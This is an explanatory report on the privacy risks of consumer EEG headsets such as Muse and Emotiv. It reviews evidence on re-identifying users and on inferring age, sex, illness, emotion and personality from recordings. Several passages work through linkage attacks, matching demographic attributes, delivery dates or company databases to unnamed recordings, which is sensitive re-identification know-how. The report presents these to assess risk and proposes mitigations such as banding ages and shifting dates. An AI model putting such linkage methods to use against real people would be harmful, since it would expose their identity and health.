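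In the third round, small groups discussed the results online. Four of the eight people invited to the group that covered EEG took part, and they left the EEG ratings unchanged. The ratings apply to EEG and magnetoencephalography together:

| Type of data | Re-identification | Singling out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw and preprocessed signals | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Power spectrum | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Average response to a sight or sound | 1.0 | 3.0 |
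| Connections between signals at different places on the head | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Pernet and colleagues put all of these in a middle category, "distinctive", for data that poses no obvious risk of re-identification but has features that can single people out. They classed 20 of the 34 data types as distinctive, 13 as "low likelihood", and only one, raw structural MRI and CT scans, as "identifiable", because those scans can show a face. Considering only the risk from the brain data itself, they concluded that scientists could share between 38% and 67% of the data types with minimal restrictions.

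The EEG power spectrum scored higher than the raw signal on both scales, which is hard to accept because anyone who has the raw signal can compute the power spectrum from it in seconds. The raw signal must therefore be at least as risky. The difference in scores may reflect how many studies have identified people from the power spectrum, rather than what someone could do with each type of data.

The low re-identification ratings rest mainly on the lack of widely available databases of brain recordings with names attached. Brain data can distinguish people, but without such a database an attacker has nothing to compare an unnamed recording with. Pernet and colleagues say in their glossary that "brain fingerprinting" cannot lead to identification for this reason, though they mention a few exceptions, including a scientist whose brain data is public under his own name. They also complain that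 researchers often write "identification" in their paper titles when they have only shown that brain recordings differ between people, which can lead lawyers to treat the data as identifiable.

This is a good argument about outsiders, because a stranger who downloads an unnamed recording from a research archive has nowhere to look up an alpha rhythm the way they could look up a face on social media. The complaint about terminology is also fair, because many of the near-perfect EEG scores were measured within a single session.

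Pernet and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that sharing brain data is, in theory, no riskier than behavioral profiling, in which companies recognize people from their clicks, typing rhythms and device details. But they also say that companies use such profiling every day to single people out for advertising, and under the EDPB's draft guidelines, recognizing people in order to treat them differently counts as identifying them.

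The group was also not a neutral sample, because the first author invited the initial participants, who suggested colleagues, and most were brain-imaging researchers with a professional interest in sharing data. Their judgment is still valuable, but they warn that a low rating doesn't mean zero risk and that the ratings may need revision as new reference databases appear.

The ratings cover research data with names and other identifying details already removed. They don't account for the ages, diagnoses and questionnaires that often accompany a recording, or for what someone could infer about a person from the signal. They also exclude people with visible abnormalities of the skull or brain. Pernet and colleagues suggest that the ratings may apply to some patients with epilepsy, provided the accompanying medical information can't be used to identify them.

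### Names from the accompanying data

That accompanying information can be more dangerous than the brain signal. Pernet and colleagues describe several ways to exploit it. A neighbor who knows that a woman took part in a study could find her row by her age and occupation. Someone else could compare ages and postal codes in the dataset with a voter register. If everyone in a study has the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that a person took part can infer their illness without finding their recording.

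*The Open Brain Consent* describes how researchers identified people in the 1,000 Genomes Project by combining its anonymized genomes with US census information and a people-search website. It argues that the risk was still low, because the researchers needed access to the genetic data and considerable technical skill. AI tools have since greatly reduced the skill needed.

*Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* cites a more alarming figure, that 15 demographic attributes are enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. However, even a unique combination of attributes reveals a name only if another source lists the same attributes next to names.

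Emotiv collects eight such attributes. Suppose the records distinguish 60 ages, two genders, left- and right-handed people, five levels of education, four answers about languages and three about music. That makes 14,400 possible combinations before counting the countries of residence and birth. A country with 10,000 users would have more combinations than users. Many users would still share a combination with others, but a large number would have a unique one.

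A professional networking profile can show someone's education, languages and approximate age, and often where they grew up. A stranger with that profile and a leaked file containing Emotiv's attributes might find a matching record without looking at the brain data. It would be harder to prove that the record belonged to that person, because someone outside the dataset could have the same attributes.

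Emotiv could use its sales records in a similar way. It stores records of purchases, correspondence and deliveries outside the user account, and its policy doesn't make clear whether it deletes them when a user deletes the account. People probably make their first recording soon after their headset arrives. If a company delivered 100 headsets a day and 2% went to one country, only about 14 people there would receive one each week. A first recording that still had its date and country could therefore be matched to a short list of likely owners, and age and gender might narrow the list to one person.

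Companies can prevent much of this fairly easily by replacing exact ages with ten-year bands, dropping the country of birth, shifting the dates and deleting serial numbers. Pernet and colleagues mention metaprivBIDS, software that finds the attributes and people most at risk in a brain-imaging dataset and then groups the values or adds noise to them.

### A company with its own reference database

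The argument that reference databases are lacking doesn't apply to a company that has one. Pernet and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with internal databases, such as hospital records, have shown that people can be singled out, but they discount the risk because hospitals control and monitor access to those records. A headset company controls access to its own database and would also benefit from searching it.

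A customer might delete her Emotiv account and later register again with a new headset. If she is left-handed and her demographic details stayed with her old recordings, the company can narrow its search for them before comparing any brain signals.

Under the invented shares used earlier, filtering by sex, age band and region reduces 500,000 users to 400. About one in ten people is left-handed, so filtering for left-handed users leaves about 40. In the simulation with laboratory electrodes at Emotiv's positions, the equal error rate was 3.02% with two reference sessions and four seconds of signal. At that rate, a search of the 40 would return about one wrong match on average and would find the woman about 97% of the time. A real Emotiv headset would probably do worse on such short recordings, but the company might have many hours of signal from both accounts.

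In this example, the demographic details narrow the search far more than the EEG does. They reduce the number of candidates by a factor of 12,500, while the EEG removes about 97% of those who remain, a factor of roughly 33. A company that deleted the details but kept the EEG would have to search all 500,000 users. At the same error rate, it would get about 15,000 wrong matches, so it would need much better software to find her.

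Emotiv states in its policy that unless the user is logged in, it is "not possible to discover or deduce" their identity from the stored recordings and experiment data. That is probably close to true today for an outsider who has only a brain recording, but it is too strong a claim about Emotiv itself or a company that buys Emotiv, particularly when the experiment data includes eight demographic details.

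### No known case

There appears to be no public record of anyone re-identifying a person from an unnamed consumer EEG recording. In covering Interaxon, Tech Times UK and Bradbury both cited Sadiq and Toorani's study of clinical EEG to question whether removing names is enough. Sadiq and Toorani warn that it may not prevent re-identification, but they didn't try to re-identify anyone and left such tests to future work.

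The evidence on brain scans is similar. *Restricted access data in the neurosciences* reported in 2023 that there was no evidence yet that anyone could use properly anonymized and defaced scans to identify a person in a large population, unless other data about that person was already available.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that outsiders find this difficult, since a researcher who succeeded would have good reason to publish. It is much weaker evidence that companies find it difficult, because a company that matched an old account to a new one would have no reason to announce it, and the customer would have no way of noticing.

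Interaxon or Emotiv could measure the risk of re-identification without naming anyone. For users with many recordings, the company could split each person's recordings into an earlier and a later half, remove the user codes from one half, and count how often software correctly matched it to the other half among all customers. Running the search with and without age, sex and region would show how much those details help. Neither company appears to have published such a test.

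## What does a recording reveal about age, sex and health?

A recording can reveal something private even if nobody learns whose it is. Software can estimate a wearer's age from one night with a Muse headband, with an average error of about seven and a half years. The evidence on illness comes mostly from hospitals and sleep laboratories, and much of it depends on heart and breathing signals as well as EEG.

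### Age and sex in Muse recordings

*Characterizing Population EEG Dynamics throughout Adulthood* (Hashemi, Pino and colleagues, 2016) analyzed recordings from 6,029 Muse users aged 18 to 88 who had opted into a research program in the app. With their eyes closed, the users spent a minute thinking of examples from different categories and then meditated. The researchers, from McMaster University and Interaxon, discarded 47% of the sessions because they were too noisy, and averaged up to five clean sessions per person.

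Older users had slower alpha rhythms. During meditation, the alpha peak frequency measured behind the ears fell by about 0.02 Hz per year of age, or half a hertz over 25 years. Women had slightly more total EEG power than men. The difference was larger in the beta band, where a 42-year-old woman typically had about 60% more power at the right forehead electrode than a man of the same age.

Hashemi and colleagues found much more variation among people of the same age than between the averages for different ages, so no one can read a person's age from these averages. Two people born in the same year can easily have alpha peaks one hertz apart, which is as much as the average slows in 50 years.

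Software has to combine many weak signs to estimate one person's age. Banville, Abou Jaoude and colleagues (2024) did this with the Muse S in *Do try this at home*. Their team, which included Interaxon staff, drew the recordings from what they call the company's "anonymized database". They used 4,191 meditation sessions and 1,020 nights of sleep, with one recording per person in each dataset. They chose only recordings with excellent signal quality, so an ordinary night might give worse results.

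Their software divided each recording into nine frequency bands. It measured the signal's strength at each of the four electrodes and how the signals at different electrodes and in different bands varied together. For sleep recordings, it did this separately for each sleep stage, which produced 3,330 numbers per night. A ridge regression, a linear formula that limits how much weight any one number gets, then estimated the person's age from the numbers.

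The researchers trained the formula on 90% of the people, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

| Recording | People | Average error | Average error when always guessing the median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditation | 4,191 | 9.27 years | 12.14 years |
| A night's sleep | 1,020 | 7.57 years | 11.42 years |

In the sleep recordings, the frequencies that mattered most to the software were 12 to 15 Hz during light sleep, the range where sleep spindles occur, followed by slow waves in deep sleep. Both are known to change with age, so the software was probably using brain activity and not just the fit of the headband.

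Banville and colleagues also analyzed 1,036 recordings from eight regular users, each followed for 153 to 529 days. Each person's average estimate stayed fairly stable over the months, but nightly estimates varied around it with a standard deviation of 3.3 to 5.5 years, depending on the person.

Averaging estimates over many nights would remove the night-to-night variation but leave most of the error. Across the 1,020 sleepers, the gap between estimated and real age had a standard deviation of 9.9 years, while the night-to-night variation averaged 4.4 years. If the regular users are typical, averaging would reduce the 9.9 only to about 8.9 (the square root of 9.9² − 4.4²). The rest of the error remains because some people's brains look older or younger than their real age every night.

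With errors that large, an age estimate is a poor replacement for the age in a user's profile. A five-year band centered on the estimate would contain the person's real age only about one time in five. A 20-year band would contain it about seven times in ten, but would rule out far fewer candidates.

The data that Interaxon's researchers called "anonymized" in this study included each user's age and sex, the recording dates, and some way of linking one person's sessions over more than a year. The researchers could tell that 138 people appeared in both main datasets. In a published chart, they randomly shifted the regular users' recording dates to protect anonymity. Interaxon may have prepared its 50,000 hours of AI training data differently. But under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a database like the one in this study would probably still be personal data for a company that kept the users'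 accounts.

### A small error that depends on knowing the answer

Kounios, Fleck and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-age estimation with a low-cost EEG-headset*, tried to estimate age from recordings made with Emotiv's EPOC X, which has 14 electrodes with wet felt pads. They recorded 91 healthy people for 12 minutes at rest and added laboratory recordings from 505 others to the training data. For people outside the training data, the model's estimates were off by an average of 11.08 years.

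The paper also reports a much smaller error of 3.68 years after a "bias correction". Age-prediction software tends to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's, so the correction estimates the usual error at each age and subtracts it, which requires knowing the person's real age. If the software gave an age of 50 for everyone, regardless of their EEG, it would be 20 years too high for a 30-year-old and 20 years too low for a 70-year-old, and the correction would make both exactly right. Kounios and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected figure is circular as a measure of accuracy.

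Before correction, age estimates from two sessions a week apart differed by 3.84 years on average. The headset's estimates were therefore fairly consistent, but often far from the person's real age.

Laboratory equipment doesn't estimate age much better than the Muse. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, report an average error of 7.33 years for SleepFM, a model that uses all the sensors of a sleep laboratory. In the benchmark *NeuroAtlas* (2026), several current foundation models had errors of about 6 to 10 years on sleep recordings. The studies cover different age ranges, so a difference of a year or two between their errors is only weak evidence that one method is better.

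The evidence on sex is more mixed. SleepFM had an AUROC of 0.86 for sex. This means that, given one randomly chosen person of each sex, the model would correctly tell which was which 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Sex differences in electrical activity of the brain during sleep* (Chapman, Najima and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of healthy sleepers and found that many common measures didn't clearly differ between men and women. The review also cites a neural network that identified sex with 81% accuracy from the clinical EEG of more than 1,000 people. But in *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), foundation models scored 0.53 to 0.64 at identifying sex on one dataset of awake people, where guessing would score 0.5. None of these tests used a headband. The difference in beta power among Muse users suggests that software could also do better than guessing with headband recordings,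 though probably not by enough to rely on for one person.

### What the health studies tested

No studies of illness are comparable to the Muse studies of age. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a review of the field, cites a meta-analysis of 43 studies that compared wearable EEG with laboratory equipment for identifying sleep stages. Studies of medical uses are more scattered and often rely on small groups and methods specific to one device.

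The largest health studies use foundation models trained on sleep recordings and add a small program for each task, such as predicting dementia. SleepFM was trained on more than 585,000 hours of sleep from about 65,000 people. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (Thapa, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, SleepFM-2, which was trained on 235,865 nights. Both models use recordings from polysomnography, the standard overnight sleep test, which measures activity in the brain, eyes, heart and muscles, as well as breathing.

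Many of their results are predictions of a future diagnosis. Researchers often score these with the C-index, the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient diagnosed sooner. Guessing again gives 0.5. The table shows the strongest recent result for each condition.

| Condition | Model | People in the test | Equipment | Result | Were the people and sites new to the model? |
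|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe sleep apnea | SleepFM | 2,436 | Sleep laboratory | 87% accuracy | New people, mostly from a study left out of the main training |
| Epilepsy | DeepEpilepsy | 118 | Hospital EEG, 19 channels | AUROC 0.76 | New people, same hospital |
| Future dementia | SleepFM-2 | Up to 4,658 at Stanford and 7,078 at Harvard | Sleep laboratory | C-index 0.89 at Stanford, 0.84 at Harvard | New people, with Harvard left out of the main training |
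| Future mild cognitive impairment | SleepFM | 5,019 | Sleep laboratory | AUROC 0.84 | New people, same clinic |
| Depression in the medical history | SleepFM-2 | Several thousand | Sleep laboratory | AUROC 0.76 | New people, same group of laboratories |
| Future substance use disorder | SleepFM-2 | As for dementia | Sleep laboratory | C-index 0.67 at Stanford, 0.68 at Harvard | As for dementia |

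Even the Harvard results don't show how a finished system would perform at a new site. The researchers left Harvard out when training the main model, but they trained the small prediction program on Harvard patients. Also, most people in these studies were patients whose doctors had sent them for a test, so they were sicker than typical headband customers.

### Sleep apnea and epilepsy

In sleep apnea, breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during sleep. Doctors grade it by the number of these events per hour, which airflow and oxygen sensors in a laboratory measure almost directly. With those sensors, SleepFM separated moderate or severe cases from mild or healthy ones with 87% accuracy and identified the correct grade out of four 69% of the time.

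EEG shows apnea only indirectly, for example through the brief awakenings that often end an episode. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Algorithms Based on Electroencephalogram in Sleep Apnea Detection* reviews attempts to detect apnea from EEG alone. Many used one or two electrodes near the top of the head, where the Muse has none, and tested the software on a held-out part of the same dataset.

But newer headbands don't have to rely on EEG. *Towards automatic home-based sleep apnea estimation using deep learning* (Retamales, Gavidia and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to estimate the number of breathing events at home from wearable sensors. In February 2026, Carleton University's *MUSE (Interaxon) project story* (2026) announced a study of whether the Muse S Athena can help detect apnea from its EEG, pulse, blood oxygen and movement data. If it can, that would help many people who don't know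 they have apnea, but Athena recordings already stored on a server may also show who has it.

Epilepsy is one of the few conditions for which a good recent study has tested EEG alone. Lemoine, Toffa and colleagues studied 846 patients at a Montreal hospital in *Improving diagnostic accuracy of routine EEG for epilepsy using deep learning* (2025). They trained their model, DeepEpilepsy, on earlier recordings and tested it on 128 later recordings from 118 other patients. The recordings lasted 20 to 60 minutes and normally included deep breathing and flashing lights, which can bring out abnormal activity.

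The model had an AUROC of 0.76. It reportedly detected 64.7% of the epilepsy cases and correctly ruled out epilepsy in 74.5% of the others. However, the counts behind those percentages add up to 167 recordings instead of 128, so at least one of them must be wrong. Doctors looking for the sharp discharges typical of epilepsy detected only 37% of cases but raised no false alarms.

DeepEpilepsy may be detecting medication and age as well as epilepsy. In the test set, 79% of recordings from people with epilepsy came from patients taking antiseizure drugs, which can change EEG, compared with 11% of the other recordings. The people with epilepsy were also younger, with a median age of 37 compared with 60. This makes the result harder for a doctor to interpret, but it matters less for privacy, because a sign that someone takes antiseizure drugs is about as revealing as a sign of epilepsy.

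Recognizing an actual seizure is much easier. SleepFM-2 had an AUROC of 0.978 on short segments from CHB-MIT, a collection of hospital recordings that contain seizures. Most people with epilepsy won't have a seizure on a given night, but a company that keeps hundreds of nights of a person's recordings is more likely to have recorded one.

### Dementia, depression and drug use

SleepFM-2's dementia scores are high partly because the model is also given each patient's age, the strongest risk factor. But a statistical test found that the recording added information beyond age, sex and body mass index (BMI). The researchers excluded anyone who already had a diagnosis or received one within a week, and followed the rest for up to six years. SleepFM did similarly well on mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia.

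Bilal, Araujo and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes*, using a separate model from IBM and the Cleveland Clinic trained on more than 10,000 sleep studies. Software sorted the patients into five groups using only their sleep signals. After adjustment for age, sex, BMI and other illnesses, patients in the highest-risk group were later diagnosed with cognitive impairment at nearly twice the rate of the lowest-risk group, and with epilepsy at 2.4 times the rate. The researchers confirmed the pattern for deaths and heart failure in an outside group of patients.

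Home headbands may eventually pick up some of these signs. *A gradual and sustainable approach to diagnosing sleep and circadian disturbances* describes slow waves, which some headbands can measure, as a possible marker of how well dementia patients retain cognitive function. Beacon Biosignals makes a medical EEG headband that researchers have used in more than 40 clinical trials, including trials for Alzheimer's disease and depression, according to MIT News' *Beacon Biosignals is mapping the brain during sleep*. Its chief executive, Jake Donoghue, describes a patient who is screened for apnea and develops Parkinson's disease years later, which makes the old recording "a window into the disease before symptoms emerged".

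In ten years, software may be able to find things in a 2026 recording that nobody can find now. That is a good reason for a doctor to keep recordings. It also gives customers good reason to worry about a company that keeps them, because they can't know when they agree to share a recording what it might later reveal.

SleepFM-2 detected depression that was already listed in people's medical history with an AUROC of 0.76. Basic information such as age and sex reached 0.64, and an ordinary sleep report, with figures such as the time spent in each sleep stage, reached 0.72 by itself. So most of what the recording revealed about depression was also in the kind of summary a sleep app shows its users, though the laboratory's version included breathing events. Treatment may again be part of the explanation, because many antidepressants reduce dreaming (REM) sleep.

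SleepFM-2 predicted substance use much less accurately, but still clearly better than age, sex and BMI, which gave C-indexes of 0.54 and 0.55. A C-index of 0.67 means the model ranks about one in three pairs of patients incorrectly. The category covers addiction and related disorders in general, and the diagnoses came after the recording, so the result doesn't show whether a headband could detect that someone had been drinking that evening.

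### How much of this comes from the brain?

High disease-prediction scores can come mostly from basic facts about the patient, such as age and sex. SleepFM had an AUROC of 0.90 for prostate cancer, but its inputs included each patient's age and sex as well as the sleep recording. If half the patients are women, a model given only the patients' sex would score 0.75, because it would rank every man above every woman and order the men at random. Age would raise the score further.

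In SleepFM-2, age, sex and BMI alone predicted 939 conditions with an average C-index of 0.683 at Stanford and 0.665 at Harvard. Adding the full recording raised the averages to 0.721 and 0.706. Elemind and Emotiv can keep some of these details after a user deletes their account, so deletion may not remove some of the best predictors.

To compare the sensors, the researchers gave SleepFM-2 one type of signal at a time. At Stanford, an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, provided 69% of the improvement from all the signals together. At Harvard, the best single signal was chest movement from breathing, with 57%. An optical pulse sensor, tested only at Stanford, provided 64%, more than any EEG channel.

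Recent Muse headbands also have an optical pulse sensor, so for many illnesses, the pulse data in a recording might reveal more than the EEG.

EEG helps more in predicting conditions of the brain and mind. In the SleepFM study, Thapa and colleagues found that brain and eye signals were the best predictors of neurological and mental disorders, although breathing was especially useful for senile dementia. When Bilal and colleagues removed the EEG from their model's input, the model assigned many patients to a different risk group.

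SleepFM-2 also identified sleep stages reasonably well from headband EEG, but its developers didn't try to predict disease from those recordings. They did try with a week of wrist-sensor movement data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Among 5,192 people, the C-index was 0.854 for Parkinson's disease and 0.860 for heart failure, again with age, sex and BMI included. A model trained in sleep laboratories can extract health information from a much cheaper sensor, but it is still unknown whether this works with four dry electrodes on a forehead.

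### When software recognizes the patient instead of the disease

Many published claims about diagnosing illness from EEG are far too optimistic because the same patients appear in both the training and the test data. Researchers often divide each recording's short windows between the two sets at random. The software can then learn what a patient's EEG looks like, along with the diagnosis attached to it, and label the test windows by matching them to that patient.

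*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) measured the effect with two public datasets. One had 121 children, about half of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the other had 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease. Aggul ran the same software on two-second windows, first splitting the windows at random and then keeping each person's windows together. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for patients and for healthy people, so guessing gives 50%.

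| Condition | Windows split at random | Test people kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease | 92.0% | 56.2% |

The test went from nearly perfect to barely better than chance. When Aggul used different people for training and testing and combined each person's windows, more advanced neural networks reached 73% for ADHD and 64% for Parkinson's disease.

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, warn that many studies train and test their software on data from the same people. Lee, Cheon and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of data leakage in estimating the diagnostic performance*, raise the same problem for psychiatric disorders. A possible extreme case is *Classification of sleep apnea syndrome using the spectrograms of EEG signals*, which lists only one apnea score and one sleep duration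 for each of four severity levels. If that means one recording per level, the software could have distinguished the levels just by recognizing four people.

The studies in the earlier table avoided this mistake, which is partly why their scores are lower than many others in the field. Banville and colleagues also avoided it.

Software that recognizes the person instead of detecting the illness is a problem in a medical study, but it could still be used to attack privacy. If a user once told an app about a diagnosis, software that recognizes their EEG could link the diagnosis to another of their recordings, even if it cannot detect the illness.

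### 80 true positives and 1,980 false ones

Even a correctly measured accuracy figure can mislead when an illness is rare. Suppose a company tests 10,000 users for a condition that 1% of them have. The test flags 80% of the users who have the condition (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity).

Of the 100 users with the condition, the test flags 80 and misses 20. Of the 9,900 without it, the test wrongly flags 20%, or 1,980. That makes 2,060 flagged users, of whom only 3.9% are ill. In general, the chance that a flagged person has the condition is:

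chance = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. The same test looks far better where the condition is common:

| Prevalence | True positives per 10,000 | False positives per 10,000 | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
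| 20% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% |
| 63% | 5,040 | 740 | 87% |

The last row uses the share of patients with epilepsy in the Montreal study. A neurologist there could take a positive result seriously, but the same result would usually be wrong for a headband customer. DeepEpilepsy's reported sensitivity and specificity are both below 80%, so at 1% prevalence, only about 2.5% of the people it flagged would have epilepsy.

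### How a wrong guess can do harm

In the 1% example, about 3.9% of flagged users have the condition, compared with 0.25% of cleared users (20 of 7,940). A flagged user is therefore about 15 times as likely to have it. An insurer that could legally use the result might make money by charging all 2,060 flagged users more, even though 1,980 of them don't have the condition.

An employer might pass over a flagged applicant for the same reason. The applicant would probably never learn about the score and so couldn't correct it. The 80 people the test correctly flags could be even worse off, because a stranger might learn about their illness before they do.

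Brain-age scores carry a similar risk. Kounios and colleagues suggest using theirs to screen people at home and in the workplace, with suitable privacy protections. The company DiagnaMed funded some of the work and has licensed the technology. Because the average error is 11 years, many healthy workers would be scored as having a much older brain than they do. Testing them again might not help, because much of the error stays the same from one recording to the next, and a manager could mistake repeated high scores for confirmation.

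Removing names from the training data doesn't stop a company from inferring its customers' age, sex or health. The company can train a model on de-identified recordings and then run it on recordings in customers' named accounts, which links the results to known customers even if the people in the training data are anonymous.

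## Can a recording reveal feelings, personality or thoughts?

EEG changes from minute to minute with what a person is doing and how they feel. Scientific American reports that companies already offer real-time scores for alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety. If such a score is accurate, anyone who obtains the raw recording could compute it for every minute the wearer had the headset on.

The evidence is good for sleep and much weaker for focus, emotion and personality. Software can also work out some of what a person is seeing or hearing, but most of the impressive results come from machines that people don't wear at home.

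### Sleepiness

Software can identify sleep stages fairly well even from a headband, so a night's recording shows roughly when the wearer fell asleep and how often they woke. Estimating how tired a person feels while awake is much harder.

In *Sleepiness but neither fluid nor crystallized intelligence can be predicted*, Fruehlinger, Paul and colleagues (2025) studied 772 people aged 18 to 30, most of them students. They used laboratory caps with gel to record participants' EEG at rest before and after two unrelated tasks, and asked how tired and exhausted they felt. They then tested whether software could predict these answers from the recordings of people left out of its training.

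The best correlations between predicted and reported sleepiness were about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, software with a correlation of 0.2 would correctly pick the sleepier of two people about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had decided in advance to call a result meaningful only if it reached 0.2 with eyes open and closed, both before and after the tasks. Sleepiness reached 0.2 only in the eyes-closed recordings made after the tasks, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

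Someone with more data could probably do better. For example, a company with hundreds of hours from one user could compare a tired evening with that user's normal evenings, which avoids the large differences between people's brains. Combining frequencies might also have helped, since the software analyzed each one separately.

Drowsiness is easier to check against an objective measure. *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026) includes a test in which software used recordings from a driving simulator to estimate the fraction of time people's eyes were closed, from 0 to 1. A simple formula based on the power spectrum had a typical error of about 0.25. Several neural networks, including foundation models, did about as well, at 0.23 to 0.26. The formula's error was 0.15 for one person and 0.47 for another, so the average is a poor guide to how well it would work for a particular user.

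### Focus and relaxation

Even a simple headband can detect closed eyes from the alpha rhythm, but closed eyes are not a reliable sign of relaxation, as a recent study of consumer headsets shows.

Beiramvand, Koivula and Lipping (2026), in *Practical flow state detection*, recorded 29 people with a Muse S and 16 with an Emotiv Insight while they played Tetris. The researchers wanted to detect "flow", the feeling of complete absorption in a task of the right difficulty. Each player chose the speed that suited them best and played five-minute rounds with a minute of rest between them. The software then had to distinguish playing from resting.

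The model was right 97% of the time when the researchers split the data at random, so that training and test data could include segments from the same person. Accuracy fell to 75% on people who weren't in the training data, which is the relevant figure for a stranger's recording.

But even 75% may have little to do with flow. People played with their eyes open and rested with them closed, so the software could have done well just by detecting closed eyes. There was also about five times as much playing as resting, so unless the researchers balanced the two before scoring, a program that labeled everything "flow" would have been right about 83% of the time. A better test would compare absorbed players with bored ones, all with their eyes open.

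The 2025 NeurIPS EEG competition's *Leaderboard* gives a more demanding test of something close to attention. The contest, held at a large AI conference, drew 1,183 teams and individual entrants. In one of its two challenges, they had to estimate from laboratory EEG how quickly people reacted to a change in contrast on a screen. *EEG Foundation Challenge* (2025) defines the score as:

score = typical error ÷ standard deviation of the true values

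The typical error here is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. Always guessing the average reaction time would score 1, and perfect estimates would score 0. The winning team scored 0.887, so its software explained about 21% of the variation in reaction times (1 − 0.887²). EEG therefore contains some information about how quickly someone reacts, but most of the variation remained unexplained even with good equipment and hundreds of teams working on it.

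Ramses Alcaide, Neurable's chief executive, told Scientific American that AI has made EEG usable in real-life environments. AI may have improved signal quality, but a focus score computed from a clean signal can still be meaningless. A company could show whether its score is meaningful by publishing how well the score predicts mistakes or slow reactions in customers whose data it did not use for training.

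### Emotions

Most studies of emotion play film clips or music to people and train software to recognize from their EEG how the clips or music made them feel. The software's accuracy depends heavily on whether it was trained on earlier recordings from the same person.

Wei-Long Zheng and Bao-Liang Lu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University recorded EEG from 15 people watching film clips chosen to make them feel positive, neutral or negative. In a 2015 paper, they trained software to identify the emotion using a person's recordings from some clips, then tested it on that person's recordings from other clips in the same session. A standard method was right 84% of the time. In 2016, they tested software on people it had not trained on, and accuracy fell to 57%, compared with 33% for guessing.

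They then adapted the software to each new person using that person's recordings, without labels showing which emotion went with which clip, and accuracy rose to 76%. A headset company has plenty of such recordings for every regular user. If its app also asked people how they felt after each session, the company would have labels too, and its accuracy might approach that for known users.

For all three results, everyone watched the same clips, so the software may partly have learned how brains respond to a particular soundtrack or a bright scene. Those cues would be absent if someone at home were sad about a phone call. Electrical signals from facial muscles, produced by smiling or frowning, could also have contributed, but the recording would be just as revealing.

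Newer models still struggle to read emotions in people whose earlier recordings they don't have. *OmniEEG-Bench* tested ten foundation models on tasks that included several emotion datasets. One of the hardest tasks was telling whether such people felt calm or excited while watching music videos. In this test, the researchers trained only a simple final step and left the rest of each model unchanged, so a company that retrained the whole model might do better.

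The same benchmark suggests that having few electrodes greatly reduces accuracy. When the researchers blanked out 60% or 80% of the electrodes, most models fell to nearly chance on most of the tasks they tried. But they chose the blanked electrodes at random for each sample. Software trained for a headband always gets its signals from the same places, so it should perform better.

One popular public dataset comes from a Muse. Jordan Bird and colleagues recorded two people in positive, neutral and negative moods, for three minutes per mood, and in 2019 reported about 98% accuracy in telling the moods apart. Because the same two people appeared in both training and testing, the result is almost no evidence that the method would work on anyone else.

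### Personality and mental ability

An employer or insurer might care more about someone's character or intelligence than about a passing mood. Landau, Cohen and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel (2020) warned that a malicious brain-controlled game could record players' EEG and infer both. Their study used resting recordings from 162 people, not recordings made during a game. They tried to predict dissociation, a tendency to feel detached from one's thoughts or surroundings, and executive functions, such as planning and resisting distraction.

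The study's best software classified people by dissociation with 73% accuracy and predicted performance on executive functions with an average error of less than 16%. Both results may be less impressive than they sound. If half the people had high dissociation, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 73% would be a modest success. If only 30% did, always answering "low" would be right 70% of the time.

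The 16% error should also be compared with a prediction made without any brain data. Suppose scores on a 100-point test follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Predicting the average score for everyone would then give an average error of 16 points.

Larger studies have mostly failed to predict personality from EEG. Psychologists usually describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Personality cannot be predicted from the power of resting state EEG*, Korjus, Uusberg and colleagues (2015) could not predict any of these traits in 289 people. The same method could tell whether people's eyes were open, so the software was working.

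*Decoding personality trait measures from resting EEG* (Jach, Feuerriegel and Smillie, 2020) found a link between EEG and agreeableness. *Can personality traits be predicted from resting-state EEG oscillations?* (2024) repeated the analysis on 772 people and found no such link, and none of the other four traits was predictable either. In OmniEEG-Bench, foundation models scored between 0.46 and 0.54 at separating more extraverted people from less extraverted ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

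Brain scans have not clearly done better at revealing personality. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues, 2026) describes similar difficulties in repeating a study that linked personality to connections between brain regions.

Researchers still find links across groups of people. *Resting‐State EEG Aperiodic Activity and Negative Affective Vulnerability*, published in October 2026, reports that the slope of the power spectrum is associated with anxiety as a lasting trait, and that neuroticism may account for part of the association. But a real link across a group, such as the slowing of the alpha rhythm with age, can still reveal little about one person.

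The evidence on intelligence is similar. Fruehlinger and colleagues tested their 772 participants on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge. Across the full sample, no correlation between predicted and actual scores exceeded 0.14. Students tend to have similar test scores, which makes differences harder to predict. The researchers lowered their threshold to allow for this and still found no consistent result.

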